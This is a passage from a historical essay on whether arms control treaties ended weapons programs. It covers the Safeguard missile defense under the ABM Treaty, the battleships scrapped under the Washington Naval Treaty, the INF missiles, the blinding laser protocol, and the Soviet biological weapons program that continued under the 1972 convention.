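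By January 1971 Kissinger was complaining that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work" while negotiating for a Washington site it did not want. In March Nixon tried to reconcile the two policies by proposing that the United States keep the four missile-field sites and the Soviet Union keep Moscow. Soviet negotiators called four sites against one "manifestly inequitable" and also rejected three against one. The final agreement followed a Soviet proposal, which the United States had at first rejected, that each side could defend its capital and one missile field.

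The treaty that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 was therefore partly a cap and partly a ban. It allowed 100 interceptors at each of two sites and 15 more launchers at test ranges, and it restricted the number and power of the radars. It barred either party from defending its whole territory, which ruled out the twelve-site plan. The agreement on offensive missiles signed alongside the treaty did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which soon mattered at Grand Forks.

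When the protocol of 3 July 1974 cut each side to one site, the Soviet Union chose Moscow and the United States chose Grand Forks. Each could switch once to the other permitted kind of location by giving notice during a treaty review year, the first of which began in October 1977. The Senate consented to the protocol on 10 November 1975, and it entered into force on 24 May 1976, according to FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* (1974). By then the Army had shut down Grand Forks. The protocol mostly confirmed what each country had built, and it cannot have forced the United States to close Grand Forks, because it allowed that site.

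### Did weak support produce the treaty?

Nixon wanted more sites than he got. Gallagher argues in *Congress and Missile Defense* that Nixon accepted two, and later one, because he feared that Congress would otherwise stop funding missile defense entirely. If so, causation ran in reverse, with the program's weak support in Congress leading Nixon to accept the treaty's limits. Raymond Garthoff, who served in the State Department's delegation at SALT, reached a similar conclusion. In a passage Spinardi quotes, he writes that the 1969 debate made the administration more committed to deployment but also showed that support would not last, so Nixon "was more ready to limit (and trade)" Safeguard.

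James Cameron's book *The Double Game* links the end of Safeguard to the rise of arms limitation. According to the summary in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Demise of America's First Missile Defense System and the Rise* (2018), Cameron used declassified conversations to show that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their own convictions about the arms race with public demands, and hid their real beliefs behind strategic language. On this account, Nixon's public statements about the merits of a treaty are poor evidence of what he would have chosen if Congress had been willing to pay for missile defense.

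The voting record partly supports the argument. Fifty senators backed Safeguard in 1969, and in 1972 the Senate approved the treaty limiting it by 88 votes to 2. Some officials had given up on parts of the plan before the negotiations ended. In January 1971 Secretary of Defense Laird told Nixon that abandoning the defense of the population "may be, on balance, a proper price to pay" for a good agreement with the Soviet Union. The Senate had not agreed to fund that defense, so the United States was offering to give up something it was unlikely to build.

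But the Senate's 62 to 33 vote in 1970 suggests that Safeguard was not about to lose everything. The two sites under construction were fairly safe while the talks continued, and the administration spent much of 1971 trying to keep four. As late as the defense plan for fiscal year 1973, the Secretary of Defense kept open the option of building all twelve. Weak support explains why Nixon gave up the larger plan easily, but it explains the loss of Malmstrom less well, since Congress was funding that site and the Army had started building it.

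### Safeguard as a bargaining chip

A different reading is that Nixon never much wanted Safeguard and built it to trade it away. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, recalled Nixon telling him soon after the announcement, "I need the system as a bargaining chip with the Russians." Nixon made the same claim in his memoirs. If this is true, Safeguard ended because it had served its purpose, and the treaty did not cut short a program that the president valued.

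There is some evidence that Safeguard put pressure on the Soviet Union. A U.S. Army history quotes Deputy Secretary of Defense Kenneth Rush calling the system a "catalyst" for the agreements during a visit to the North Dakota site in September 1972. He said that the Soviet negotiators had worried most about defensive systems, while the Americans wanted limits on offensive missiles. Rush was defending a program on which the government had spent billions, but the negotiations support his account, because the Soviets were eager for a separate agreement on defenses and the Americans had to insist on linking it to offensive weapons.

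It is much less certain that Nixon had planned to use Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Spinardi found no definitive evidence either way in the archives, and the memoirs were written afterward by someone with an interest in looking farsighted. Kissinger advised Nixon in May 1969 that a complete ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest". Nixon also kept pressing for defense of the population, the part of the plan that Congress liked least and that several of his own officials would have dropped. He would have had little reason to take on that fight if he had wanted only a bargaining chip. Garthoff thought that Nixon personally favored a thin national defense against China and wrongly expected the Soviet Union to want one too.

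The first American offer at the talks also fits this reading poorly. Five months into the negotiations, the administration proposed an arrangement that would have required scrapping Safeguard in exchange for a site that nobody had funded, which is not usually how someone uses a bargaining chip they have built up. The confusion is more consistent with an administration that wanted a defense, discovered how little of it Congress and the Soviet Union would accept, and then traded the rest for what it could get. Nixon may well have told Wiesner that Safeguard was a bargaining chip and meant it, since a president can want a weapon and also see its trading value.

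### The sites that the treaty stopped

On 27 May 1972, the day after the signing, the Secretary of Defense suspended construction at Malmstrom and future work at every other site except Grand Forks. *Safeguard Montana Complex* explains that the treaty permitted only one site among American missile fields and that the United States was building two. Malmstrom was then about 10 percent complete. Workers had reached the second level of the long-range radar building but had poured little concrete for the other radar.

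The government waited until the Senate had approved the treaty and the treaty had taken effect before making the decision permanent. Two days later, on 5 October 1972, it terminated the construction contracts. In September 1973 it hired contractors to restore the land. They cut away the exposed steel, filled the holes for the interceptors, and spread topsoil and grass seed over the foundations. By July 1974 only the unfinished radar building remained above ground.

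Malmstrom is about as clear a case as there is in the record of a treaty ending a weapons project. The article applied directly to the site, the order came within a day, and no official had moved to cancel the project on other grounds. The treaty also ended the work at Whiteman, where preparations had started, and at Warren. Its effect on the rest of the twelve-site plan is harder to judge, because the Senate had been refusing to fund those sites for two years.

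The fate of the proposed Washington site shows how much the decision still depended on Congress. The treaty allowed a site there, and the administration and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one. On 27 June 1972 the House rejected a ban on it by 261 to 128, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 477* (1972). But opposition in Congress and among the public led the administration to drop the idea quietly, and that year's spending bills contained no money for it. The 1974 protocol then removed a right the United States had already decided not to use.

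### How Congress closed Grand Forks

The decision to wind down Grand Forks came more than two years before the famous votes. In the summer of 1973, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told the Army to plan for reduced operations in fiscal year 1977. In February 1974 he told Congress that the site would run at full capacity for only a year and afterward on "a less than full time basis". Baucom writes that the department had planned to deactivate the site on 1 July 1976, the start of fiscal year 1977 under the calendar in use in 1973. The sources agree on the timing but differ on whether Schlesinger meant to cut back the site or close it.

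The Army gave Grand Forks a limited defensive mission on 1 April 1975. Crews installed the last interceptors on 17 and 18 September. Full operation began on 28 September according to one Army history, and on 1 October according to another, by the U.S. Army Center of Military History. The earlier date is probably the first day of routine operation and the later one the official target, since the first history notes that the site was ready three days early.

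That history also dates the House Appropriations Committee's recommendation to close the site to 28 September, which is doubtful because that day was a Sunday. The committee had received Defense Department studies of the site's weaknesses in September, and it must have made its recommendation by 2 October, when the full House voted to deactivate the system. Schlesinger appealed to the Senate the next day. The Senate Appropriations Committee took his side in its report of 6 November.

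Senator Edward Kennedy, a leading opponent in 1969, proposed on 14 November that the Senate follow the House, and lost narrowly. On 18 November he offered a compromise that would keep the Perimeter Acquisition Radar and close everything else. It passed by 52 votes to 47. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* puts the Senate's decision about 48 days after full operation, and 18 November is exactly 48 days after 1 October.

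A committee from both chambers adopted Kennedy's provision, and the House approved its report by 314 to 57 on 12 December (Voteview, *94th Congress > House > Vote 576*, 1975). That vote covered the whole defense budget, so the large majority is little evidence of members' views on Safeguard. President Gerald Ford signed the bill on 9 February 1976. It limited the site's operating money, except the radar's, to the "expeditious termination and deactivation of all operations" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *2/9/76 HR9861 Department of Defense Appropriation Act 1976 (3)*, 1976). In his signing statement, Ford objected to two other provisions, one on Angola and one on ammunition plants. The library's file on the bill contains no recommendation to resist the closure.

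The mission formally ended on 10 February, and operators turned off the computer that ran the Missile Site Radar at 2:58 that afternoon. *MSR Deactivation*, a page that collects staff recollections and a historic site's account, shows that Safeguard had at least a limited mission for ten months and was at full strength for more than four, contrary to the popular belief that it worked for a single day. The Center of Military History dates Congress's vote to February 1976, but both chambers had decided long before then, and only the law itself dates from that month. The Army removed the interceptors by the end of the fiscal year and converted the remaining radar to early warning.

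One of those recollections shows how the treaty came to be credited with ending the project, although the order came from a spending law and the treaty would have let the workers stay. Bob Gamboa, who had worked there for the contractor Western Electric since the digging began, remembered "terminating the project due to the SALT talks with the Russians". The workers at the site had good reason to connect the closure with the talks.

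### Why the money stopped

By 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. The House Appropriations Committee concluded that these missiles had "essentially nullified" Safeguard, and the Defense Department had told the committee that an attack with them could overwhelm the site. Even if every interceptor destroyed a warhead, 100 interceptors could stop only 100 warheads, and an attacker could add warheads without adding missiles. The committee also cited the exposed radars.

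Opponents had made much the same argument in 1969 and lost. It had since become stronger because the new warheads, only a forecast in 1969, now existed. Nixon, whose pressure had rescued the program, had also left office, and Ford made no comparable effort. By Nixon's own account, only 20 senators had supported Safeguard and 46 had opposed it before he spoke about it on television.

The treaty had removed two reasons to fund Safeguard. Until 1972 a senator could support it as a way to help the talks, and Gallagher believes that Congress allowed some of the work for that reason. This argument was much weaker after the signing. A senator could also have accepted a poor first site as the start of a better system, but the treaty now prevented any expansion. Spinardi thinks this mattered even to committed supporters, who found the expense hard to justify once Grand Forks had to be the only site.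 The Historic American Engineering Record likewise reports the argument that one site was of doubtful use and that the treaty left no way to strengthen it.

Popular accounts most often attribute the site's closure to its running costs, and this explanation is the hardest to assess separately from the others. The site opened with 450 soldiers, 170 Army civilians and 1,300 contractors, but the Senate committee called the cost of running it small compared with the nearly $6 billion already spent on the program. Congress approved more than $90 billion for defense that year and could have afforded the site, but the cost mattered because members had been told that the site would defend hardly anything.

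No one powerful had much reason to fight for the site either. The Army's missile defense agency preferred a new design, and Bell wanted to leave the field. Langdon had the most to lose, since about 1,500 people, roughly a third of the town's population, worked on the project. No contract or treaty obliged the government to keep the site. Spinardi uses this to explain why the billions of dollars invested in Safeguard did so little to protect it.

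### The case for keeping it

Schlesinger argued for operating the site in a letter of 3 October 1975 to John McClellan, the chairman of the Senate committee. He wrote that running such a complicated system would teach the Army things that tests could not, that the Perimeter Acquisition Radar could help warn of an attack over the Arctic, and that the United States should not give up its only missile defense without a concession from the Soviet Union. McClellan's committee added that after so much spending it made sense to run the site for a while before putting it into storage.

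Congress accepted the argument about the radar and kept the radar. The argument about experience was reasonable, and Major General Robert Marshall, who managed the Army's missile defense program, told Congress in 1976 that losing the planned year of operation had harmed the program. But this was an argument for a year of training and data, and those who made it accepted that the site would not stay in full operation as a defense. Knowledge of the department's own plans undermined the effort to reverse Kennedy's amendment. If Baucom's date is right, the Senate dispute was about less than five months.

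The argument about a Soviet concession was stronger. A critic quoted by the Historic American Engineering Record called the closure "unilateral scrapping" of a defense already paid for, on the "fuzzy hope" of Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow and gave nothing in return when Grand Forks closed. Still, it is unclear what it would have conceded to remove 100 interceptors that its new missiles could overwhelm, especially once it knew that the Americans were planning to cut back the site anyway.

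### Grand Forks without the treaty

If the talks had failed in 1972, the Army would probably have finished Malmstrom. It had planned to open Whiteman in 1975 and Warren in 1977. The Soviet Union would still have deployed its new warheads, and perhaps more of them. Congress would have faced the same complaints about several sites instead of one. The Army's estimate of 20 missiles saved assumed two sites without treaty limits, so the defense would have been weak even without the treaty's cap, which weakened it further.

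The treaty's larger effect may have been on Safeguard's successor, Site Defense, which the Army was developing to protect silos with an improved Sprint and many smaller radars. Each unit would have about 100 interceptors, and the Army could add units as the Soviet threat grew. But the treaty allowed it to deploy only one such unit at a missile field. Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* (1975) records that the Senate refused, by 54 votes to 39, to stop work on Site Defense in June 1975. Congress was evidently more willing to develop a better defense than to keep the existing one. But it soon ordered the Army to abandon the planned prototype and do only research. Funding for all missile defense had been $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1972, and the department asked for only $440 million three years later.

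Without the treaty, the government might have replaced Safeguard instead of closing it. This is only a possibility, because a replacement would have needed several more years of large budgets from a Congress that had accepted the first sites reluctantly. Schlesinger's 1973 instruction came a year after the signing, which is consistent with a treaty effect, but the known reasons for doubting the system were older. The treaty most likely brought forward the closure of Grand Forks by some years, because it left the site with no larger system to join.

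Events after 1976 are further evidence that legal limits were not the main obstacle at Grand Forks itself. The United States could have returned up to 100 interceptors to the site at any time until it left the treaty in 2002, or moved its one permitted defense to Washington in a review year, but it did neither.

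## Treaties that ordered weapons scrapped or stopped

The ABM Treaty ended work at Malmstrom because it permitted a site at only one missile field. Other agreements have gone further and named weapons that their owners had to destroy or renounce. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for battleships, the INF Treaty of 1987 for missiles, and a 1995 protocol for blinding lasers. The texts establish what the parties had to give up, at least for the ships and missiles, but not whether they would have given it up anyway.

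### Battleships on the building slips

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began to compete in building capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battle cruisers. The American plan was the largest. In 1916 Congress had authorized ten battleships and six battle cruisers, and by November 1921 the Navy had finished only one of the sixteen.

On 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap the other fifteen American ships. According to his speech, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the ships would have totaled 618,000 tons, and the government had already spent more than $330 million on them. Some were from 60 to more than 80 percent complete. Hughes then listed the ships that Britain and Japan should give up in return.

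| Country | Unfinished and planned ships in Hughes's proposal | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 battleships and 6 battle cruisers, all under construction | The Navy finished 2 battleships, turned 2 battle cruisers into aircraft carriers and disposed of the other 11 ships |
| Britain | 4 battle cruisers, with some money spent but no keels laid | Britain canceled all 4 |
| Japan | 7 ships (1 afloat, 4 under construction, 2 with only material gathered) and 8 more on paper | Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu*, turned 2 ships into aircraft carriers and gave up the rest |

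Four of the ships that Japan had planned but not started building were to carry 18-inch guns, larger than the treaty would allow. Hughes also proposed scrapping 44 older capital ships, although Britain had already disposed of some of its share.

The delegates changed the list of ships to be scrapped before they signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. Japan insisted on keeping *Mutsu*, which it regarded as finished, and gave up an older battleship instead. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States complete two battleships and Britain build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. In exchange, the United States would scrap two more old ships and Britain four.

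The Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States under *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name and tonnage every capital ship that each navy could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of the rest. A navy had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make a condemned ship useless for combat. It had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either the engines or both the conning tower and the side armor. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, and the Navy Department sent out scrapping orders as soon as diplomats had signed the ratification papers.

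No country had the right to inspect another's navy. Each navy only had to report basic facts about replacement ships, such as their dimensions and the date work began. This was probably enough, because a battleship spends years in a shipyard and is hard to hide.

### Would the money have run out?

Congress was already losing interest in the American ships. It voted money for them one year at a time, and the General Board, which advised the Navy on shipbuilding, complained in both 1919 and 1920 that the program was falling behind. In January 1921 the Senate asked for a six-month halt while the Navy studied whether it needed more aircraft and submarines instead. By that autumn, all six battle cruisers and six of the nine battleships were still not close to launching.

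According to a U.S. Navy history, voters in 1920 had rejected President Woodrow Wilson's agenda, including a plan for more than 50 additional first-line vessels, and his successor, Warren Harding, saw political advantage in arms limitation. Weak support for the ships may therefore have encouraged Harding to seek a treaty, which would make the treaty partly a result of the program's troubles as well as a cause of its end. Cutting costs was also a stated purpose of the treaty, whose preamble refers to reducing "the burdens of competition in armament".

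The battleship *Washington* allows an unusually direct test of the budget explanation. It was afloat and more than 75 percent complete when the treaty stopped its construction. *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, from the same class and program, survived only because of the bargain over *Mutsu*, and the government paid to finish both. It would presumably have paid to finish *Washington* too. This reasoning doesn't extend to the ships that had hardly progressed beyond the keel, because Congress could have underfunded them for years, and some would probably never have been finished.

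Britain stopped work on its four battle cruisers within a week of Hughes's speech, almost three months before any country signed the treaty. *Disarmament*, a newspaper dispatch sent from Washington on 18 November, reports that the decision strengthened senators who wanted the United States to stop building at once. The British were acting on an agreement they expected, since Hughes had just named those four ships in public and offered to give up fifteen American ships in exchange. The war had also left Britain short of money and looking for relief.

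Japan's case depends most on what its rivals would have done without the treaty. Its program cost nearly as much as the American one and weighed far more heavily on its smaller economy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates regarded the naval race as a heavy economic burden. They would have found it hard to stop alone while the United States was building fifteen ships. Hughes made the same point about all three countries, telling the conference that no naval power should have to make the sacrifice by itself.

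The General Board had opposed Hughes's plan. It wanted to finish every ship under construction, arguing that these ships had brought Japan to the conference, but Hughes overruled it. So the Navy did not use the treaty as an excuse to drop ships it no longer wanted, although Congress may have done so. The treaty almost certainly caused the destruction of *Washington* and probably of some of the Japanese ships already under construction. Its effect on ships that were only planned is much more doubtful, since governments often plan more ships than they build.

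### Missiles destroyed in front of inspectors

The INF Treaty covered weapons already in service. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a truck-mounted nuclear missile, against targets in Europe and Asia. The United States responded in 1983 by stationing Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the talks at first covered only missiles in Europe. Negotiators later extended them to the whole world and added shorter-range missiles. President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

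The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union eighteen months from its entry into force to destroy their shorter-range missiles and until 1 June 1991 to destroy the rest. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the totals as 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the treaty was the first in which the superpowers agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals and eliminate an entire category of nuclear weapons.

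A country could remove the nuclear device and guidance equipment from a missile before destroying it. Crews then burned or blew up the rocket stages and cut up the launchers. The treaty therefore eliminated the missiles and launchers but left each country with the nuclear material from its warheads.

Inspectors had to be sure they were looking at the right missile. Lajoie, who headed the new American On-Site Inspection Agency, describes in *The INF Treaty* how one of its teams checked the first SS-20s at the Kapustin Yar test range. Soviet crews had opened both ends of each missile's launch canister, and the Americans took measurements until they were satisfied that it held an SS-20. In the treaty's first three years, 129 American inspection teams and 64 escort teams took part in this work, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union destroyed its last missiles in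 mid-May 1991. On 28 May an American officer at Sarny, in Ukraine, certified the destruction of the last launchers and transport vehicles, four days before the deadline.

Verifying that nobody was making new missiles was harder. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had produced the SS-20 and also made the SS-25, a larger long-range missile that the treaty permitted. The Moscow Times (2012) explains that inspectors had to make sure no forbidden missile was leaving the plant inside a permitted one. American inspectors therefore monitored Votkinsk continuously, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

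### Gorbachev or the treaty?

Many people would credit the end of these missiles to Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, and see the treaty as a formality. It is hard to imagine the treaty without a Soviet leader who badly wanted one. Earlier talks had collapsed in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out over the new American deployments. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, but by July 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists, it had agreed in principle to exchange data, let Americans watch the missiles' destruction and open its missile facilities to inspection. It also agreed to destroy exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States.

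Gorbachev's rise to power helps explain why the two governments reached an agreement. It explains less well why the United States scrapped 846 missiles, which he did not control. The United States had only recently deployed many of them, causing serious political difficulty for its European allies, and was not seeking to retire them unilaterally. The INF Treaty explains the American reductions much better than any change in Moscow does.

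Gorbachev could have withdrawn the SS-20s from Europe by his own order, but a later leader could have returned the mobile missiles to their old positions within days. Burning the missiles made that impossible. The treaty also committed the Soviet military to a public timetable with foreign witnesses, and the destruction continued for three years through growing political disorder.

The Soviet Union may have given up less under the INF Treaty than it appears from the numbers. It kept long-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets, and its economy was in trouble. The country dissolved seven months after the last launchers were cut up at Sarny. Without a treaty, Russia and the other successor states might have retired many SS-20s during the 1990s for lack of money, though perhaps not all. The treaty probably brought the missiles' retirement forward by several years and made it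 complete. It remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2019.

### A laser the Army had just ordered

The Laser Countermeasure System was a laser that a soldier could fire from an M-16 rifle. The Army wanted it to find and disable enemy gun sights and other optical equipment, but it could also burn a human retina at 3,000 feet. Blinding lasers were new and hardly any army had one, whereas the battleships of 1921 came from a long tradition and the INF missiles were already deployed. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, knew of only one blinding laser that had entered service, on British warships in the early 1980s, and Britain had since abandoned it. She took part in the negotiations as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which campaigned for the ban.

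Sweden first proposed banning blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). The proposal attracted little interest for two decades, partly because many governments considered the weapons science fiction. It first had a real chance when the parties to a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons agreed to hold a review conference in Vienna in autumn 1995. At a preparatory meeting that January, the United States was the only delegation to oppose a new protocol on lasers.

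Pressure on the Pentagon then grew. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) described ten American laser weapon programs and warned that the Army's rifle-mounted laser was about to become the first to enter full-scale production. Norinco, a Chinese company, had meanwhile offered a portable laser for sale with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress urged Secretary of Defense William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding.

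The Army still awarded a production contract on 31 August. Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995) reports 20 weapons for $12 million, while Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports 50 weapons for $16.8 million. On 1 September, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and announced that the United States would support negotiations on a ban. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye, or the eye with glasses or contact lenses. The Army replied that its weapon targeted optics and that the new policy did not affect it.

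The conference opened on 25 September. On 5 October its committee settled the text of the protocol, and that day Deputy Secretary of Defense John White ordered the Army to stop the program. The Pentagon announced the decision on 12 October, and the conference formally adopted the protocol on 13 October. The protocol did not enter into force until 30 July 1998. The Senate had still not approved it by then, according to Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998). The United States therefore had no treaty obligation to end the program when it did, so if the protocol contributed to the decision, it did so through the negotiations.

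### The reasons the Pentagon gave

In his letter to the Army, White cited "a variety of reasons" without explaining them. At the briefing on 12 October, the Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon linked the decision directly to Vienna. He said that the United States had a chance to stop the spread of a dangerous new weapon, and that Perry wanted the country to lead by renouncing such lasers itself.

Bacon also said that civilian leaders had found the weapon to be of little real value, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*. Its backpack was so heavy that the soldier could carry nothing else. Another senior official, Jan Lodal, told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements".

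General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, agreed to drop the project but wrote that the project was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, Army project manager John Gresham later blamed the public stigma of laser weapons. None of these officials said the protocol's wording had forced the Army to stop.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons did not clearly ban the Army's laser, and a government that wanted the weapon could have argued that it was legal. Article 1 forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions, but it doesn't forbid making them. Ten states had wanted to ban production, but four objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Article 3 exempts blinding that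 is a side effect of using lasers against optical equipment, and the Army said its laser was meant for use against such equipment. Doswald-Beck disputes that the exemption would cover an attack on a soldier looking through binoculars, since the beam would pass through the lenses without harming them and strike the eye.

The policy and the protocol also influenced each other. The American delegation brought Perry's definition to Vienna, and Article 1 largely follows it. But Perry announced his policy three weeks before the conference, when other governments, members of Congress and campaigners were asking what position the United States would take there. The prospect of an agreement had forced the Pentagon to decide whether it wanted to defend blinding lasers. Arkin reports an intense internal debate that summer, in which officials at first continued to resist a ban.

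### The laser without the protocol

The Army had already canceled one blinding laser without a treaty. NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* reports that in December 1983 the Army dropped C-CLAW, a system for blinding optical sensors and soldiers in close combat, because it ranked too low among research priorities. The Special Operations Command gave up the Dazer, a hand-held laser, at about the time of Perry's announcement, but its spokesman told the Roanoke Times that the decision came earlier and was not a direct result of the new policy.

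By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in these programs and concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. The organization was campaigning for a ban, but the Pentagon's own remarks in October agree with its conclusion.

The rifle laser had still progressed further than its predecessors. The Army had spent $23 million on it, signed a contract and planned to buy about 2,500. Without the Vienna conference, the first batch would probably have reached soldiers for testing. The Pentagon had scheduled another review for early 1997, before full production, and the laser could easily have failed it because it was heavy and had few uses. The negotiations seem to have ended the program at least a year early. Their effect may have been much larger if Chinese sales had given the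 Army a new argument for keeping the weapon.

Norinco apparently withdrew its laser from the market after the conference, and Doswald-Beck found no evidence in 1996 that other countries were pursuing similar projects. The Pentagon later canceled several more American programs, although Human Rights Watch suspected in 1998 that it was modifying some of the weapons to dazzle people instead.

### What the three agreements had in common

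All three agreements defined the weapons they covered, some more strictly than others. Nobody could dispute which ship was *Washington*, and an inspector could identify an SS-20 by measuring it. The laser protocol relied on what a weapon's designers intended, so the Army could maintain to the end that its laser was allowed. The laser's fate therefore depended more on the people in charge and less on the text.

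How treaties were checked depended on how easily the weapons could be seen. Governments could see a half-built battleship without inspectors. Missiles on trucks were harder to spot, so the two superpowers accepted foreign officials at their bases and factories to make the INF ban credible. Governments decided against a production ban on lasers small enough to fit on a rifle, partly because they could not check it in time. They had less need to check because few of them wanted the weapon, although an army with a strong reason to want one could have made it in secret.

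In 1922 and 1987, the United States secured cuts in Japanese battleships and Soviet missiles in exchange for cutting its own. No country could have obtained its rivals' cuts just by canceling its own program. The exchange is good evidence that the agreements themselves mattered, because a government that only wants to save money has no need to bargain for months over what others will scrap. The laser protocol involved no comparable exchange. The Pentagon wanted to discourage other countries from building laser weapons of this kind, but it canceled its own without waiting for them to do the same.

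Political leaders wanted a deal in all three cases, and twice they overruled a military service that wanted to keep its weapon. They might have found another way to cancel the weapons without a treaty. The treaty contributed more to the outcome where a leader needed another government's consent. Hughes could not have stopped Japanese shipbuilding on his own, and Gorbachev could not have removed the Pershings from Germany, whereas White stopped the laser with a letter.

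The weapons in these agreements were also the ones that countries could agree on. Hughes had proposed limiting the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well as capital ships, but the 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of none of the first three. The Vienna conference met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, which armies were using all over the world, but that October it deadlocked on them and adopted only the protocol on lasers.

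## Programs that continued, changed form or came back

Governments scrapped battleships under the Washington treaty and missiles under the INF treaty, but both kinds of weapon returned after the treaties ended. Some other programs never stopped. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons program while signing a ban on such weapons, and the nuclear powers kept testing underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

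### A program that grew under a ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that month and ratified it in 1975. It had used natural strains of disease for its weapons since 1928, and it now wanted to improve on them by genetic engineering in a much larger program. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the decision to start that program to between 1969 and 1971, so Soviet leaders were already doing what the convention forbade when they signed it.

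Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business but reported to the military. Estimates of the program's size differ, partly because writers count different things. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts the peak at 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, including factories and test grounds.

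Soviet scientists studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen, according to defectors' reports in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology). Zilinskas lists eleven that attack people, including smallpox and the Marburg virus, and four that attack livestock. One aim was to create a plague strain that Western antibiotics could not cure. The stockpiled weapons still used older, unmodified strains because the modified ones were not ready until around 1990.

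The program owed a good deal to scientists looking for money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West and that generals would pay for it to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas, who heard much of this history from former weapons scientists, warns that the remark may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program, needed a new justification for it because some of his colleagues thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

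Soviet security officers told the scientists that the United States still had a secret program. American agencies had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s by feeding the Soviet Union false information. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in the book summarized by FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. However, no known Soviet document or witness shows that the deception influenced the decision, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had enough reasons without it.

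The convention may have made the weapons more attractive. Zilinskas thinks that Soviet planners valued diseases that no enemy knew about or could prepare for, and that they expected to keep the secret. A ban that other countries obeyed would increase that advantage. The ban also had a disadvantage for Moscow, which could not deter anyone with a weapon it denied having. All the Soviet archives on the decision remain closed, and the scientists who talked did not have the clearance to know what the General Staff intended.

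### Why nobody stopped it

The British draft of the convention included a ban on research and a way of checking compliance. American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The best chance to expose the program came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested several times, and Moscow accused them of damaging the convention. Without a right to inspect, the United States could not prove its case. American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to a book summarized by FAS.

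In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the program. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately in May 1990 and asked for a quiet settlement. They did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was ending the Cold War on terms they liked, and they later treated the Russian president Boris Yeltsin with the same care. Foreign visits to some sites began in 1991, and Alibek defected the next year.

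Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to end. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories, but it never let them in. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records the government's denial that it has biological weapons and continuing Western doubts about its compliance. The Soviet Union faced only accusations, some of them public, for breaking the convention for nearly two decades.

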